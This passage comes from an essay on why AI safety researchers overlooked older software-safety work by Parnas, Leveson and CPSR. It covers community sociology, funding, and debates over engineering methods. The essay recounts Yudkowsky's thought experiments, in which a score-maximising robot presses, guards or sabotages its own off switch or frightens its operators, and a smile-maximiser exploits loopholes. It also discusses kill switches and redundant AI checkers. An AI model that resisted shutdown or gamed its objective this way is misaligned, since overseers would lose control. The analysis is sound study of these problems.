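Software safety, Leveson's profession, never broke up, and its work went into the standards that engineers must meet before they can sell or operate a dangerous machine. The aviation industry's DO-178B, from 1992, requires much stricter checks on software that could bring down an aircraft than on software whose failure would only be a nuisance. An international standard of 1986 covers software in the safety systems of nuclear power stations. Another, from 2006, classifies the software in medical devices by how badly a failure could hurt someone. These standards deal with the same problems as Leveson's field, but they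 did not come only from her work, since the first version of the aviation standard came out in 1982.

Engineers who apply such standards do much of their writing in certification files and company procedures, which outsiders seldom see. A machine-learning researcher could fly every week on aircraft that had passed these checks without knowing the checks existed. But the specialists were still working, and many taught at universities. The end of the Cold War can explain why CPSR's campaigners were silent about nuclear software, but not why AI safety researchers didn't consult software safety engineers.

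### How AI safety organised itself

Ahmed started her study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to AI safety, shortly before his exchange, FTX, collapsed. She explained why in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast interview with Hendrix (2024). As a graduate student at Berkeley, she had noticed a tightly knit group at AI events who were interested in AI safety but not yet part of the mainstream, and she thought the new money would give them much more influence. Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang worked with her on this study and a companion one about the daily work of alignment researchers, according to an announcement from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP).

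They examined four kinds of activity the community uses to produce and pass on its knowledge. Ahmed presented the findings at Stanford in November 2023, and Valenzuela and Harding (2024) summarised her talk in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*. She called AI safety an "epistemic culture", meaning a community with its "own terminology, source texts, and knowledge claims", and stressed its close ties to the rationalists and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

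One of the four activities is online community-building, which includes forums such as LessWrong and career advice from organisations such as 80,000 Hours. The Alignment Forum accepts contributions only from people its moderators regard as experts, so it works partly like a journal. Newcomers learn from such places what to read, which helps explain the missing citations. A student might begin with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, ask 80,000 Hours where to work and then join the discussions on LessWrong. Few people she met along the way would have any reason to recommend Parnas.

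Another such habit is forecasting. On sites such as Metaculus, users publish estimates of when AI will reach various abilities. Ahmed argued that these forecasts also motivate research and attract recruits, especially when AI improves faster than people had predicted. Habits like these direct attention to machines that don't yet exist. A reader trying to estimate what AI will do in ten years may not think of a 1985 argument about a missile shield as evidence.

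Most of the research comes from company laboratories and from non-profits that effective altruists fund, increasingly with academic partners. Much of the technical work appears at ordinary computer science conferences, so the community was never isolated. But *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) records that it still had no conference of its own in 2021, and its workshops took place at the big AI and machine-learning meetings. Outside their own forums, AI safety researchers mostly met people who trained neural networks and were much less likely to meet people who certified aircraft software.

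The last activity is prize competitions, which Ahmed considered less important than the others. One example is the AI Worldviews Contest, which the foundation Open Philanthropy opened in March 2023. Schukraft (2023) reported 135 entries and prizes of 25,000 to 50,000 dollars. The foundation wanted essays that might change its mind about when transformative AI would arrive and how great the risk of catastrophe was. It was paying people to challenge its views, so it was not closed to disagreement. But it had chosen the questions, and an entrant who knew the history of unreliable military software could have used that history only as evidence about dates and probabilities.

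Prizes account for only a small part of the money in the field. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) traced the larger grants in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*. Their discussion of AI safety draws on documents, 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with people in effective altruism, existential-risk research and transhumanism, and 15 later interviews. They report that Open Philanthropy, by its own account, directed more than 270 million dollars to safety-focused AI research between 2016 and 2023, including 30 million to OpenAI and 14 million to MIRI. The total is nearly a thousand times the EFF's gift to CPSR, without adjusting for inflation.

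Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation, had earlier been unwilling to fund MIRI. In 2011 he explained that he knew little about AI and that few of the people who ought to know had endorsed the institute. By 2015 the foundation had changed its mind, after informal conversations with researchers and investors who had publicly warned of global catastrophe. Bostrom's book and an open letter on AI also influenced Karnofsky. In 2016 he wrote that no academic or other field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. He added that he knew of nobody who had clearly put more thought into the subject than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI.

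He had a reasonable case on machines more capable than people, since neither Parnas nor Leveson had written much about them. But the way he and his colleagues looked for expertise affected what they found. People who have already warned of a coming catastrophe are a natural place to start, but they are unlikely to suggest a specialist in radiation machines. Effective altruists also rank causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Software safety had professional specialists and official standards, so it would probably not have ranked as very neglected. Donors who follow this rule will tend to favour subjects that nobody seems to have worked on.

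Age reinforced the effect. Taillandier and colleagues, citing surveys from around 2019, describe effective altruists as mostly between 25 and 34. People of that age were born between about 1985 and 1994, around the time Parnas resigned from the missile-defence panel in June 1985 or later. One of the interviewees said of the movement's leading advocates that "everybody is self-taught" and thought critics were right to raise it, but also felt that the movement had largely made up for the lack of professional training. People who teach themselves can read widely, but they have no set syllabus to introduce them to the classic failures of an older profession.

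Ahmed's study is limited evidence on this point. She and her colleagues described how one community holds together, without examining neighbouring communities in depth or measuring what the community's members had read. Their work can therefore show that AI safety has its own source texts, but not that those texts crowded out others. The study also appeared in a special issue on AI and the concentration of power, whose editors wanted to publish criticism that had been hard to place elsewhere. The contributors reviewed one another's papers, and Ahmed openly criticised the community in her interview with Hendrix. None of this makes her description wrong, and members of AI safety would recognise the forums, forecasts and prizes. But her judgements about the community's influence call for more caution than her account of how it works.

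In the same interview she said that the history of AI comes up far too rarely and asked what had become of the expert systems of the 1980s, the programs CPSR had criticised.

### The complaint about insularity

Others have argued that this way of organising research has become a weakness. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a 2025 article in Transformer, Celia Ford wrote that AI safety researchers had built a parallel system in which people could train, find money and publish without leaving a small social world, much of it in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Colleagues, funders and friends in that world are often the same people. Ford thought this made researchers quick and cooperative but also left them open to groupthink.

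One of her examples resembles the problem of the missing citations. Many newcomers to AI safety work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find out what the individual parts of a neural network do. Academic researchers in language processing have complained that these newcomers "don't meaningfully engage" with the established conferences and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" methods others had already published. Those methods were recent, available online and written for people who worked on the same kind of program. If AI safety researchers missed them, the age of the writings by Parnas and CPSR can't have been the only obstacle.

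David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to. Not publishing there would also keep their work from the readers most likely to point out an older source.

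People outside the field also helped keep it separate. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics had dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that if he worked on AI safety, he would stop getting funding and could not support as many students. An engineer with a secure career in software safety had similar reasons to avoid a subject that many colleagues thought was science fiction.

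Some researchers defend the arrangement. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in advanced AI are like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to spend writing papers. Academic peer review also has serious faults, and tired reviewers now hand some of the work to chatbots.

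These are good reasons to publish quickly on a forum, but they don't justify skipping the reading. Parnas's essays are short, and nobody had to wait three months to read them.

Ford's criticism also came from within the network she described, since Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. One Transformer reader agreed with her and added that isolation had also left the field unable to explain itself to the public, whereas climate scientists had at least made their research understandable.

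*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct to address the problem. It builds on Ahmed's findings, including the community's reliance on trust and reputation and the risk that its members will come to think alike. The code includes documenting claims, disclosing attempts to break one's own safety measures and making research materials public, so that outsiders can test the results. This would make mistakes easier to find. It would do less about neglected books, because someone who has read them would still have to join the discussion and mention them.

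Another argument for openness uses the field's own mathematics. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT presented it at the Stanford workshop, as Valenzuela and Harding describe, and based it on a result he had proved with Simon Zhuang. Suppose a person cares about several separate things, but a machine's objective includes only some of them, perhaps because the others are hard to measure. Under mild assumptions, a machine that optimises for long enough will make the person's situation arbitrarily bad, because it improves the things in its objective by taking from those left out. For example, if a town council asked such a machine for cheap buses and fast roads but forgot to mention clean air, the town would eventually lose its clean air.

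Hadfield-Menell then replaced the several things one person wants with the wishes of several people. The same proof implies that anyone whose wishes the designers leave out will end up actively worse off, so AI safety researchers have a reason of their own to bring in more people. Members of the audience pointed out that the proof assumes the things people want are independent of one another, and that the conclusion might not follow without this assumption. The argument also concerns people whom AI systems affect, so it gives no particular reason to invite a retired critic of missile defence, who would be invited for his knowledge.

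### Professionals acting together

CPSR also differed from AI safety in how its members tried to influence events. They were employees and academics who organised as a profession, with dues, chapters and a newsletter, and told the public what they thought their own technology could not do. AI safety grew mainly through research, and philanthropists funded much of it.

Patrignani was replying to a 2024 column in Communications of the ACM that called for reviving the older model. The columnist wanted computing's professional societies to take up the "baton of social responsibility" that CPSR had dropped when it dissolved. A survey of thousands of AI researchers had just found deep concern about the risks of AI, so the columnist looked for the word "risk" in the call for papers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. It appeared only in a warning that papers breaking the rules "risk being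 removed without consideration". The columnist concluded that worries on this scale needed collective action, and doubted whether a field divided among several rival associations could manage it.

In July 2026 employees of AI companies did act together, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Like CPSR's members, they used their technical standing to address the public about a technology they understood better than most. But CPSR's founders at PARC were criticising weapons that the Pentagon wanted and that their own employer was not building. According to Finn and DuPont, their managers neither supported the campaign nor threatened them over it. Workers at an AI company who call for restraint are talking about their employer's main business. CPSR was also an organisation that could hold meetings, train speakers and analyse one Pentagon plan after another for years, whereas the letter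 was a single act.

CPSR's history offers some warning of what happens to such efforts. The group grew while the public was afraid of nuclear war and shrank when that fear passed, although the software had not become any more trustworthy. Once its members no longer agreed on their cause, a donor with a clear purpose could decide which work continued.

### Why nobody searched

Old papers were easy to get for most of the period in question, so distance in time and social life does not explain the missing citations well. Google Scholar opened in 2004, ten years before MIRI's agenda. Parnas published his essays in *Communications of the ACM*, whose back issues are online, and the RISKS Forum has a public archive. Anyone who knew what to look for could have found the main documents in an afternoon.

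It was hard to know what to search for, because the two groups used different words. The critics wrote about software reliability, battle management and strategic defence. Members of the rationalist lineage wrote about friendly AI, and later about alignment and existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted to find links between AI safety and older engineering, but their search required a term for AI and one for safety. It could easily have missed the most famous paper in the dispute, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, whose title contains neither.

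People usually get past such barriers with help from someone who knows both vocabularies, such as a teacher who mentions a paper or a referee who lists missing references. The dispersal of CPSR removed many of the people who could have done this, and AI safety researchers' habit of publishing on their own forums left fewer opportunities for it. This is the strongest form of the social explanation, and it remains plausible even after the papers went online, because people still needed a reason to read them.

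But the same explanation does not account for why mainstream researchers, who had referees and well-read colleagues, left out the critics just as MIRI did. Russell and colleagues omitted them in the magazine of the main American association of AI researchers, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, written by laboratory and university researchers, omitted them too. Finn and DuPont say that computer professionals in general have largely forgotten CPSR's history, so AI safety researchers were no more forgetful than the rest of their profession.

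A division between AI and the rest of computer science may explain part of this. According to the columnist in *Communications of the ACM*, AI researchers have long had their own associations and conferences, and many computer scientists feel that the ACM "lost" the subject years ago. Parnas and Borning had both made their cases in the ACM's magazine, but the AI researchers who wrote the agendas, whether or not they had ever looked at LessWrong, belonged to a neighbouring profession with different meetings and reading.

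The founders could also find old and distant sources when they wanted them, as their citations of Poe and Sagan show. Whoever found Sagan's book had gone looking for the history of nuclear near-disasters, but stopped at the work of a political scientist and did not reach the computer-reliability critics.

The social explanation accounts best for the neglect of CPSR. Its campaign had ended, its own profession had forgotten it, and its name would not have occurred to anyone searching for work on intelligent machines. This explanation works less well for Leveson, who was still teaching and had published *Engineering a Safer World* only a few years before the agendas appeared. It explains little about formal verification, which the founders cited.

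Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about advanced technology since the 1980s, blames the field's ideas more than its social habits. In a comment on mistakes in building up AI safety, he wrote that its researchers assume any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal, with a single point of view and a need to survive. He thought this assumption had placed the problems in "a dangerously narrow frame". Someone who pictures the danger that way has little reason to look up a paper about torpedo software, even if it is easy to find.

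## Second explanation: AI safety was working on a different problem

An AI safety researcher could accept Drexler's account of the field and still deny that neglecting the reliability critics did any harm. On this view, the critics feared that AI would fail at the job people gave it, while the founders of AI safety feared that it would become extremely good at a job people had described badly. Someone working on the founders' problem in 2015 could have read everything Parnas had written about software and found little to use.

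### What Parnas feared from artificial intelligence

Parnas's own writings support this contrast. One of his eight essays of 1985 concerns artificial intelligence, which planners were considering for the missile shield's battle-management software. He noticed that people used the term in two senses. Some meant any program that solves a problem that previously only human intelligence could solve. Parnas had seen outstanding programs of this kind, but each relied on sound methods suited to its own problem, and he found no general technique that would help with missile defence. Others meant a way of writing programs, in which programmers ask human experts for their rules of thumb, or heuristics, and turn them into code.

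Parnas thought heuristic programming was dangerous. The rules that experts give are incomplete and contradict one another, so programmers add a rule for each case the program gets wrong until it seems to work. By then nobody understands the program well enough to say when it will fail. He also doubted that any human expert could reliably tell a warhead in flight from a decoy, which would have left missile-defence programmers with no expertise to copy.

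His view had hardly changed when he wrote *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a column for Communications of the ACM. He accepted heuristics only for choosing between answers that are all acceptable, or for speeding up a search that would find a solution or show that none exists even without them. He called all other heuristic programming untrustworthy, and he included machine learning because a program that learns from data may fail in unusual situations.

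Parnas illustrated the point with a 1967 doctoral thesis, which described a program that seemed to understand drawings. A user could sketch some shapes and ask whether there was a triangle inside a rectangle. Parnas, who was on the examining committee, asked to try the program himself and made it fail repeatedly. The supervisor, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, answered that the system "was not designed for antagonistic users".

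Parnas mentioned in the column that famous people feared AI would make human beings superfluous, but only to set that fear aside. When a reader took it to be his own, he replied in Communications of the ACM's *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks* that he did not share it and was concerned about untrustworthy programs. Parnas (2018) ended the slides for a talk in Montreal, *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, with the advice "Fear sloppiness, not power." He did not argue that powerful machines would be safe, but he seems to have thought the question distracted from whether a given machine was fit to use.

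Some of Parnas's criticism is out of date. He wrote in 2017 that neural networks could perform only simple tasks and that conventional programs generally did better. He took the distorted letters that websites use to block bots as proof that computers could not read as people do, but neural networks can now read them. But his warning that the dangerous programs are those that almost always work, because people learn to depend on them, applies more strongly to a capable system than to a poor one.

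Other computer scientists shared his priorities. About thirty years after Parnas resigned from the missile-defence panel, a post on the blog of Communications of the ACM cited him as a model and dismissed the fear of machines taking over as science fiction. Its author complained that a petition against autonomous weapons, signed by several professors of computer science, never mentioned that the weapons might go wrong. The post concluded that the "most menacing risk" in AI "is stuff that does not work."

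The same post contains an example that doesn't fit this conclusion. Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to control their emissions properly only during official tests. Someone remarked at the time that a learning algorithm could have found the same trick without any intention to cheat, if it led to better results. Such a controller would have worked very well by the measure its makers gave it, and this is the kind of danger the founders of AI safety had in mind.

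### A robot that fills a cauldron

Yudkowsky described his version of that danger in a 2016 talk at Stanford, which MIRI published in abridged form as *AI Alignment*. He borrowed a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and cannot make it stop. In his example, programmers build a robot for the job and give it a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome. The score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and the robot chooses the actions with the highest expected score.

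The programmers care about many things that this function omits, such as whether the workshop floods or somebody drowns. The omission does no harm while the robot can only fill the cauldron or leave it empty, but it matters once the robot is capable enough to have other options. The robot also never has a reason to stop, because it cannot be certain that the cauldron is full. If another bucket would raise the probability from 0.99 to 0.999, the robot scores higher by pouring it. Testing the robot against its specification would reveal no fault.

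Yudkowsky then asked how to give the robot an off switch. An engineer who fits an emergency stop to a lathe must make sure that pressing it stops the lathe. Unlike a lathe, a robot that maximises a score might gain by keeping the operator's hand away from the switch.

Suppose the programmers add a second rule: once somebody presses the button, the robot scores 1 for shutting down safely and 0 for anything else. If it can fill the cauldron with probability 0.9 and shut down with probability 0.99, its expected score is higher with the button pressed, so its best plan is to press the button itself or frighten the programmers into pressing it. If shutting down were the harder task, its best plan would be to keep people away from the button.

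The obvious repair is to make the two prospects equal. The programmers add a correction, θ, to the score for shutting down:

θ = (best expected score for filling) − (best expected score for shutting down)

In the example θ is 0.9 − 0.99, or −0.09. With the button pressed the robot expects 0.99 − 0.09, which is 0.9, the same as when the button isn't pressed. It no longer has a reason to press the button or to guard it. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, because θ makes up for whatever it loses by sabotaging it. If the robot cuts a wire and its chance of shutting down falls to 0.1, θ rises to 0.8, and the total is still 0.9. Yudkowsky described further attempts that also failed, and called the problem open.

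Parnas and CPSR gave examples of trouble caused by a flock of geese, a failing chip or an enemy's new decoy. In Yudkowsky's examples, the machine causes the trouble through its own search for a higher score, which improves as the machine does.

### Rockets and cannonballs

At the end of 2015, Nate Soares, a co-author of MIRI's research agenda, explained where he thought this work belonged. In MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, he asked readers to imagine a world that had learned to fly before discovering calculus or the laws of planetary motion, and now wanted to put people on the Moon.

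Engineers planning a Moon mission would need safety engineering to build a rocket that did not explode, including materials with a good margin of strength, an escape system for the crew and life support. They would also need a landing site, and Soares called choosing one target selection. For AI, this means deciding what people should use a powerful system for, a question he left largely to moral philosophy. Even with a sound rocket and a good landing site, the engineers would not know which way to point the rocket. If they assumed that rockets travel in straight lines, they would aim at the Moon and miss. MIRI had chosen to work on alignment theory, the study of how to steer a powerful system towards any chosen goal at all.

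The travellers' first useful question might therefore be what angle and speed would put a cannonball into orbit around a perfectly spherical Earth with no air. A practical engineer would object that nobody intends to fire rockets out of cannons, but Soares argued that people who cannot solve the simple case do not yet understand the real one. MIRI's equivalent was the problem of programming a computer with enormous computing power, an internet connection, an automated factory and plenty of money to make as much diamond as possible. Soares thought that programmers who could do this reliably would have solved a large part of alignment, even though nobody needs that much diamond.

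In his Stanford talk, Yudkowsky used the Poe essay that MIRI had cited in its agenda to defend the same habit of ignoring practical limits. Poe had ruled out a chess-playing machine because an opponent's choices make the game unpredictable. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described, in passing, a method that would play perfectly on a computer of unlimited power. IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until 1997, but from 1950 people at least knew what they were trying to approximate. Yudkowsky thought alignment researchers were still in Poe's position, because nobody could write the program even for an unlimited computer.

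MIRI's belief that the theory was missing explains its choice of reading better than any lack of contact with engineers. An engineer needs a design to examine, so people who hold that belief will turn to logicians. Soares added that machines more intelligent than people might be decades away and might not resemble any existing software, so it was hard to tell which safety engineering would be useful for them.

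He called the engineers' work "indispensable" and wrote that nobody could separate it from building AI, just as aircraft designers cannot leave safety to a committee. He expected it to become a firm part of AI culture as the field matured. His argument gave MIRI a good reason to leave safety engineering to the companies and laboratories building AI systems, but it did not justify those builders neglecting it.

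His division also rests on a rather narrow view of safety engineering. Strong materials and escape systems protect a crew when something breaks, but Leveson also worried about machines that do exactly what their designers specified, like the pill dispenser that reliably releases the wrong dose. So the claim that engineers studied failure, while AI safety researchers studied systems that succeed at the wrong goal, fits Parnas's essays on AI much better than it fits Leveson's work.

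### What the rationalists borrowed

The rationalists did look to other kinds of engineering. Yudkowsky told his Stanford audience to treat alignment "like a cryptographic rocket probe". Rockets put materials under stresses that ordinary vehicles never meet, and he expected algorithms to break in new ways when people ran them at more than human intelligence. He chose a probe because its builders may get only one attempt. They can design it to accept new software from Earth, but if a fault cuts off the updates, they lose the probe.

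Cryptography was useful because code-makers assume an intelligent opponent. Yudkowsky did not claim that an AI system would be hostile, and he thought it might look for ways around its designers' safeguards only if they had made a mistake. He thought designers should therefore ask whether a system would still be safe if it suddenly became all-powerful, even if they did not expect that to happen. A system that would be dangerous with unlimited power is in some sense already searching for harmful options and failing to find them, and he saw no reason to write such a program.

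One of Yudkowsky's examples shows how his concern differs from Parnas's complaint about heuristics. Programmers build a machine to make people smile, and at first it does so by making them happy. As it becomes more capable, it proposes injecting them with heroin. The programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs, and the machine seems well behaved again until it works out how to make people's brains overproduce their own opiates, which the penalty doesn't cover. Parnas distrusted programs patched rule by rule because some unforeseen case would always turn up. Yudkowsky distrusted patches too, but in his example the machine's search for ways to make people smile leads it to the cases the patches miss.

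Yudkowsky tested proposed goals as a code-breaker tests a new cipher, by looking for ways to defeat them. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, had suggested at a conference that a machine should aim to get better at compressing data about its surroundings, or describing it more briefly. Science does this, and Schmidhuber thought art did too. Yudkowsky stood up and pointed out that the machine could score higher by building a device that encrypts long streams of ones and zeros, so that they look random, and then reveals the key. The key would immediately let the machine describe the whole stream briefly, without anyone having learned any science.

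Rationalists often call this way of thinking the "security mindset", a phrase they took from the security specialist Bruce Schneier. While a cautious programmer blocks the attacks she can imagine, one with the security mindset assumes that she has missed some and looks for a design whose safety doesn't depend on her having thought of everything.

These fields suited the problem as MIRI saw it, but MIRI adopted their attitudes more than their procedures. Yudkowsky learned from NASA and cryptography to take the difficulty seriously, start early, work on a small piece, and state ideas precisely enough for others to refute them. The last of these was also a working method, since cryptographers make progress by publishing designs for their colleagues to break, and his audience heard several designs broken in an hour. From space engineering he took the idea of having only one chance, but not the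 hazard analysis and reviews engineers use to prepare for it, even though Leveson's discipline of system safety had begun in aerospace.

### Byrnes and Achiam

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who counts himself among those worried about human extinction, wrote on Twitter in 2021 that the "wholesale rejection" of other fields' safety practice was one of the "dumbest mistakes" very clever people had ever made. A year later he said alignment researchers should write a specification, hundreds of pages long, describing how an AI system should behave in various uses and how much error people could tolerate.

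Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied in February 2026 with a LessWrong post, *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Byrnes had worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. He did not claim expertise in high-reliability projects, but his colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor that had to work inside the Sun's corona.

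According to Byrnes, engineers who build such devices must know exactly what the device should do in every situation that matters, and what heat, vibration or sabotage it will meet. They need models that connect each component's tolerances to the performance of the whole and predict, with some confidence, that the device will work. The models include the chance that parts will fail, which is why engineers add spare parts, safety margins and inspections.

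Engineers also test the device, but a pass is not enough. A good test yields many measurements to compare with the model, because a mismatch may expose something nobody had thought of. Normally nobody trusts the device until a realistic full-scale test has also matched the predictions. Engineers verify and validate the software during construction. All this depends on competent people who care about the result even when nobody is watching, and on an organisation that studies its near misses.

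Byrnes then imagined that somebody owned an AGI and wanted it to make 250 billion dollars as Jeff Bezos did, by founding and running a company. Byrnes's old firm could write a specification for a sensor, requiring it to report a certain quantity at fixed intervals with no more than a stated amount of noise and drift. Nobody could have written a specification for Bezos's work in 1994. It could not have said how to run Amazon's later cloud computing business, because the modern form of that business did not yet exist. An AGI founder would likewise be valuable because it could do things its owners had not thought of. It would also make decisions too fast, and in too many places, for people to check them.

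Byrnes concluded that the engineers' standards still apply to AGI. His colleagues could test their solar sensor for heat and radiation on Earth, but it had to work the first time it entered the corona, and it did. People could likewise test an AGI under safe conditions, but once such systems were spreading through the world and could seize power permanently, there would be no second attempt. Only deep understanding gives engineers a chance in that position. He guessed that a specification for an AGI would have to describe its motives more than its actions, and admitted that he did not know how to write one or test it.

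Byrnes therefore accepted part of Achiam's criticism but applied it to OpenAI and the other companies racing to build AGI. If the engineers' standard is the minimum, he argued, these companies are the ones failing to meet it. In his opinion, they lack the time and the culture to do so, and mostly lack the desire.

Byrnes's example of the solar sensor fits Parnas's account of engineering quite well. Heat and radiation act on a sensor according to physical laws, so engineers can calculate how it will behave in a place where they have never tested it. Parnas's objection to SDI was that nobody could do this for a very large program. Byrnes in effect asks for the kind of understanding engineers have of the sensor, but for something much less predictable than the program Parnas had in mind.

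### Specifying what a machine must not do

Byrnes anticipated the objection that people only have to specify what an artificial Bezos must not do, such as break the law, not what it should do. He replied that a clever machine that obeys the letter of a list of prohibitions will find the gaps, however long the list is. If the machine obeys the spirit of the list, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages, but nobody knows how to build a machine that reliably obeys the spirit of either.

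One commenter pointed to STAMP, Leveson's theory of accidents, and STPA, the hazard analysis based on it. The commenter said that engineers need to specify only the unwanted outcomes and the hazards that could lead to them, not everything a system does. For example, if lightning must never strike a device, the engineers cannot control the lightning, so they treat "outside during a thunderstorm" as a state to prevent.

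This answers part of the dilemma, because Byrnes assumes that the machine reads the list. In Leveson's method the list is for the designers, who can enforce it with controls outside the machine as well as inside it. They might deny an AI system the password to a bank account instead of telling it not to steal. Another commenter similarly proposed a switch, isolated from any network, that cuts the power to a data centre. Engineers can fully understand such a switch even if they cannot understand the AI running there.

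How much this helps depends on the machine. An isolated switch avoids the problem with Yudkowsky's button only while the AI can't influence the people who decide when to use it. Byrnes's artificial founder would have staff, money and customers, and its owners could hardly block every way it might do harm without also making it unable to run a company. But most AI systems have much narrower jobs, and for those the commenters' advice is practical. Researchers had already begun to apply Leveson's method to the loss of control over AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025).

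Another reader, who had worked on highly reliable computer networks, suggested building a dependable system out of undependable AIs. If one copy in a thousand misbehaves, others can check it. Three independent checkers that each miss one problem in a thousand would all miss the same problem once in a billion cases. But Parnas had warned that engineers could rely on spare components only when failures were independent. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may well miss the same problems, and the chance of all three missing one would then be closer to one in a thousand.

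### Present systems and future ones

Some of Achiam's proposal has already happened. A commenter noted that much of the safety work on systems such as ChatGPT consists of writing a very large specification of how the model should respond to requests for a bioweapon, medical advice and so on, and that this specification grows as the models improve. Byrnes thought that the people worried about extinction who had joined this effort were wasting their time.

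His reason was that reliability in testing does not guarantee reliability in use. Another commenter wanted AI companies to aim at very high success rates on small tasks, say 99.99 per cent. Byrnes compared this to making cars safe on a warm, dry indoor track at less than ten kilometres an hour. A car that was almost perfectly reliable there could still be useless at speed in cold rain. He was willing to believe that language models could become that reliable at a specific task in a specific situation, but despite years of trying, nobody had yet made one that users could not trick into breaking its rules.

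This is a fair warning about AGI, but it is a poor reason to neglect current AI systems if millions of people already use them. Meyer (2025), the computer scientist who built contracts into a programming language, argued in *AI for software engineering* that writing instructions for an AI is a form of requirements engineering, which he ranks among the hardest parts of software engineering. For the systems that people use now, software engineering and AI safety have largely the same problem. Another reader of Byrnes's post observed that people were already deploying many dangerously insecure AI agents, and that an engineer's habits would reduce the harm.

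So the different problem is a much better excuse for the rationalist lineage than for the machine-learning lineage. MIRI was trying to develop a theory for machines that did not exist. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* dealt with robots and learning programs that people were building or could soon build, in homes, offices and factories, where there is plenty for a hazard analysis to cover. MIRI has since taken some interest in reliability engineering. In 2025 it published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, in which an engineer from oil refining and chemicals explains how his profession assesses the risk of equipment failure and applies its concepts to AI.

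Even for future machines, the argument depends on a prediction. Soares thought that advanced AI might not resemble any existing software, and Byrnes still expects AGI to be something other than a language model. If they are wrong, the experience engineers gain with today's systems will carry over, at least in part. Parnas held that the best software methods work only for people who have already built and maintained similar systems, and that nobody had that experience with missile defence. If Byrnes is right, the builders of the first AGI will lack it too.

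## Third explanation: the older engineering knowledge was wrongly set aside

Soares and Byrnes gave reasons for setting aside the engineers' methods, at least until somebody understands the machines in question. Other writers, most of whom know Leveson's work well, think this was a mistake from the start. They accuse AI safety researchers of misunderstanding what safety is, in a way that engineers had recognised and corrected long before. If they are right, reading the older work would have changed the research itself.

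### Safety as a property of the whole system

Their central claim is that nobody can judge whether a part is safe by examining it alone. An engineer can measure a component's reliability on a bench, but its safety depends on the rest of the system, including the other machines, the people who use it and the organisation that decides what they do with the results.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the lessons of past disasters, describes a machine-learning model that helped to decide which high-risk patients in American health care received extra care. Its developers used the cost of each patient's treatment as a measure of how ill the patient was. Because of inequalities in the wider society, Black patients in the United States spend far less on health care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model consistently underestimated their needs.

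Suppose a clinic employs an extra nurse for patients whose treatment will probably cost more than 10,000 dollars in the coming year. Two patients have equally severe heart disease. One is white, sees specialists regularly and will cost 12,000 dollars. The other is Black, has more trouble getting appointments and will cost 8,000. The clinic's model predicts both costs exactly. Its software follows the rule and puts only the first patient on the nurse's list, and the nurse visits everyone on the list. An inspector who checked the model, the rule and the nurse separately would pass all of them, but the second patient would still go without the nurse's help.

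A test for bias might not catch the problem either, since the model predicts both patients' costs exactly. According to Kroll and colleagues, the real developers worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure hid it.

An analyst using Leveson's method would start with the loss, a seriously ill patient who gets worse for lack of care. The hazard is a list that omits someone as ill as the people on it. To look for that hazard, she would have to compare the list with the patients' diagnoses, a step that isn't needed to check a prediction about money. She might then change what the model predicts, or let doctors add patients to the list.

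This was more than a badly chosen specification, the failure of validation that Russell and colleagues had already described. The specification was bad only because of who gets appointments, which is a fact outside the model. In a country where everyone received the same treatment for the same illness, the same model would have been a reasonable guide.

Moving a part from one system to another can also make it dangerous. When Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner, it told regulators that the subsystem had already been proven in the KC-46, a military tanker. Kroll and colleagues write that the airliner's version differed in important ways unknown to pilots, and that fatal accidents followed.

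By the same reasoning, a system's design can make an unpredictable part harmless. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wrote the blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* after a workshop at MIT on STAMP, Leveson's theory of accidents (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). He imagined a system whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". However clever the model inside it is, the system can only give one of those two answers, because its engineers built it that way. Snover accepted that AI can do devastating harm. His example is convincing because the list of outputs is so short. An AI system that writes programs or sends emails has no such list, so its engineers have to find some other limit.

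### The cleaning robot and its critics

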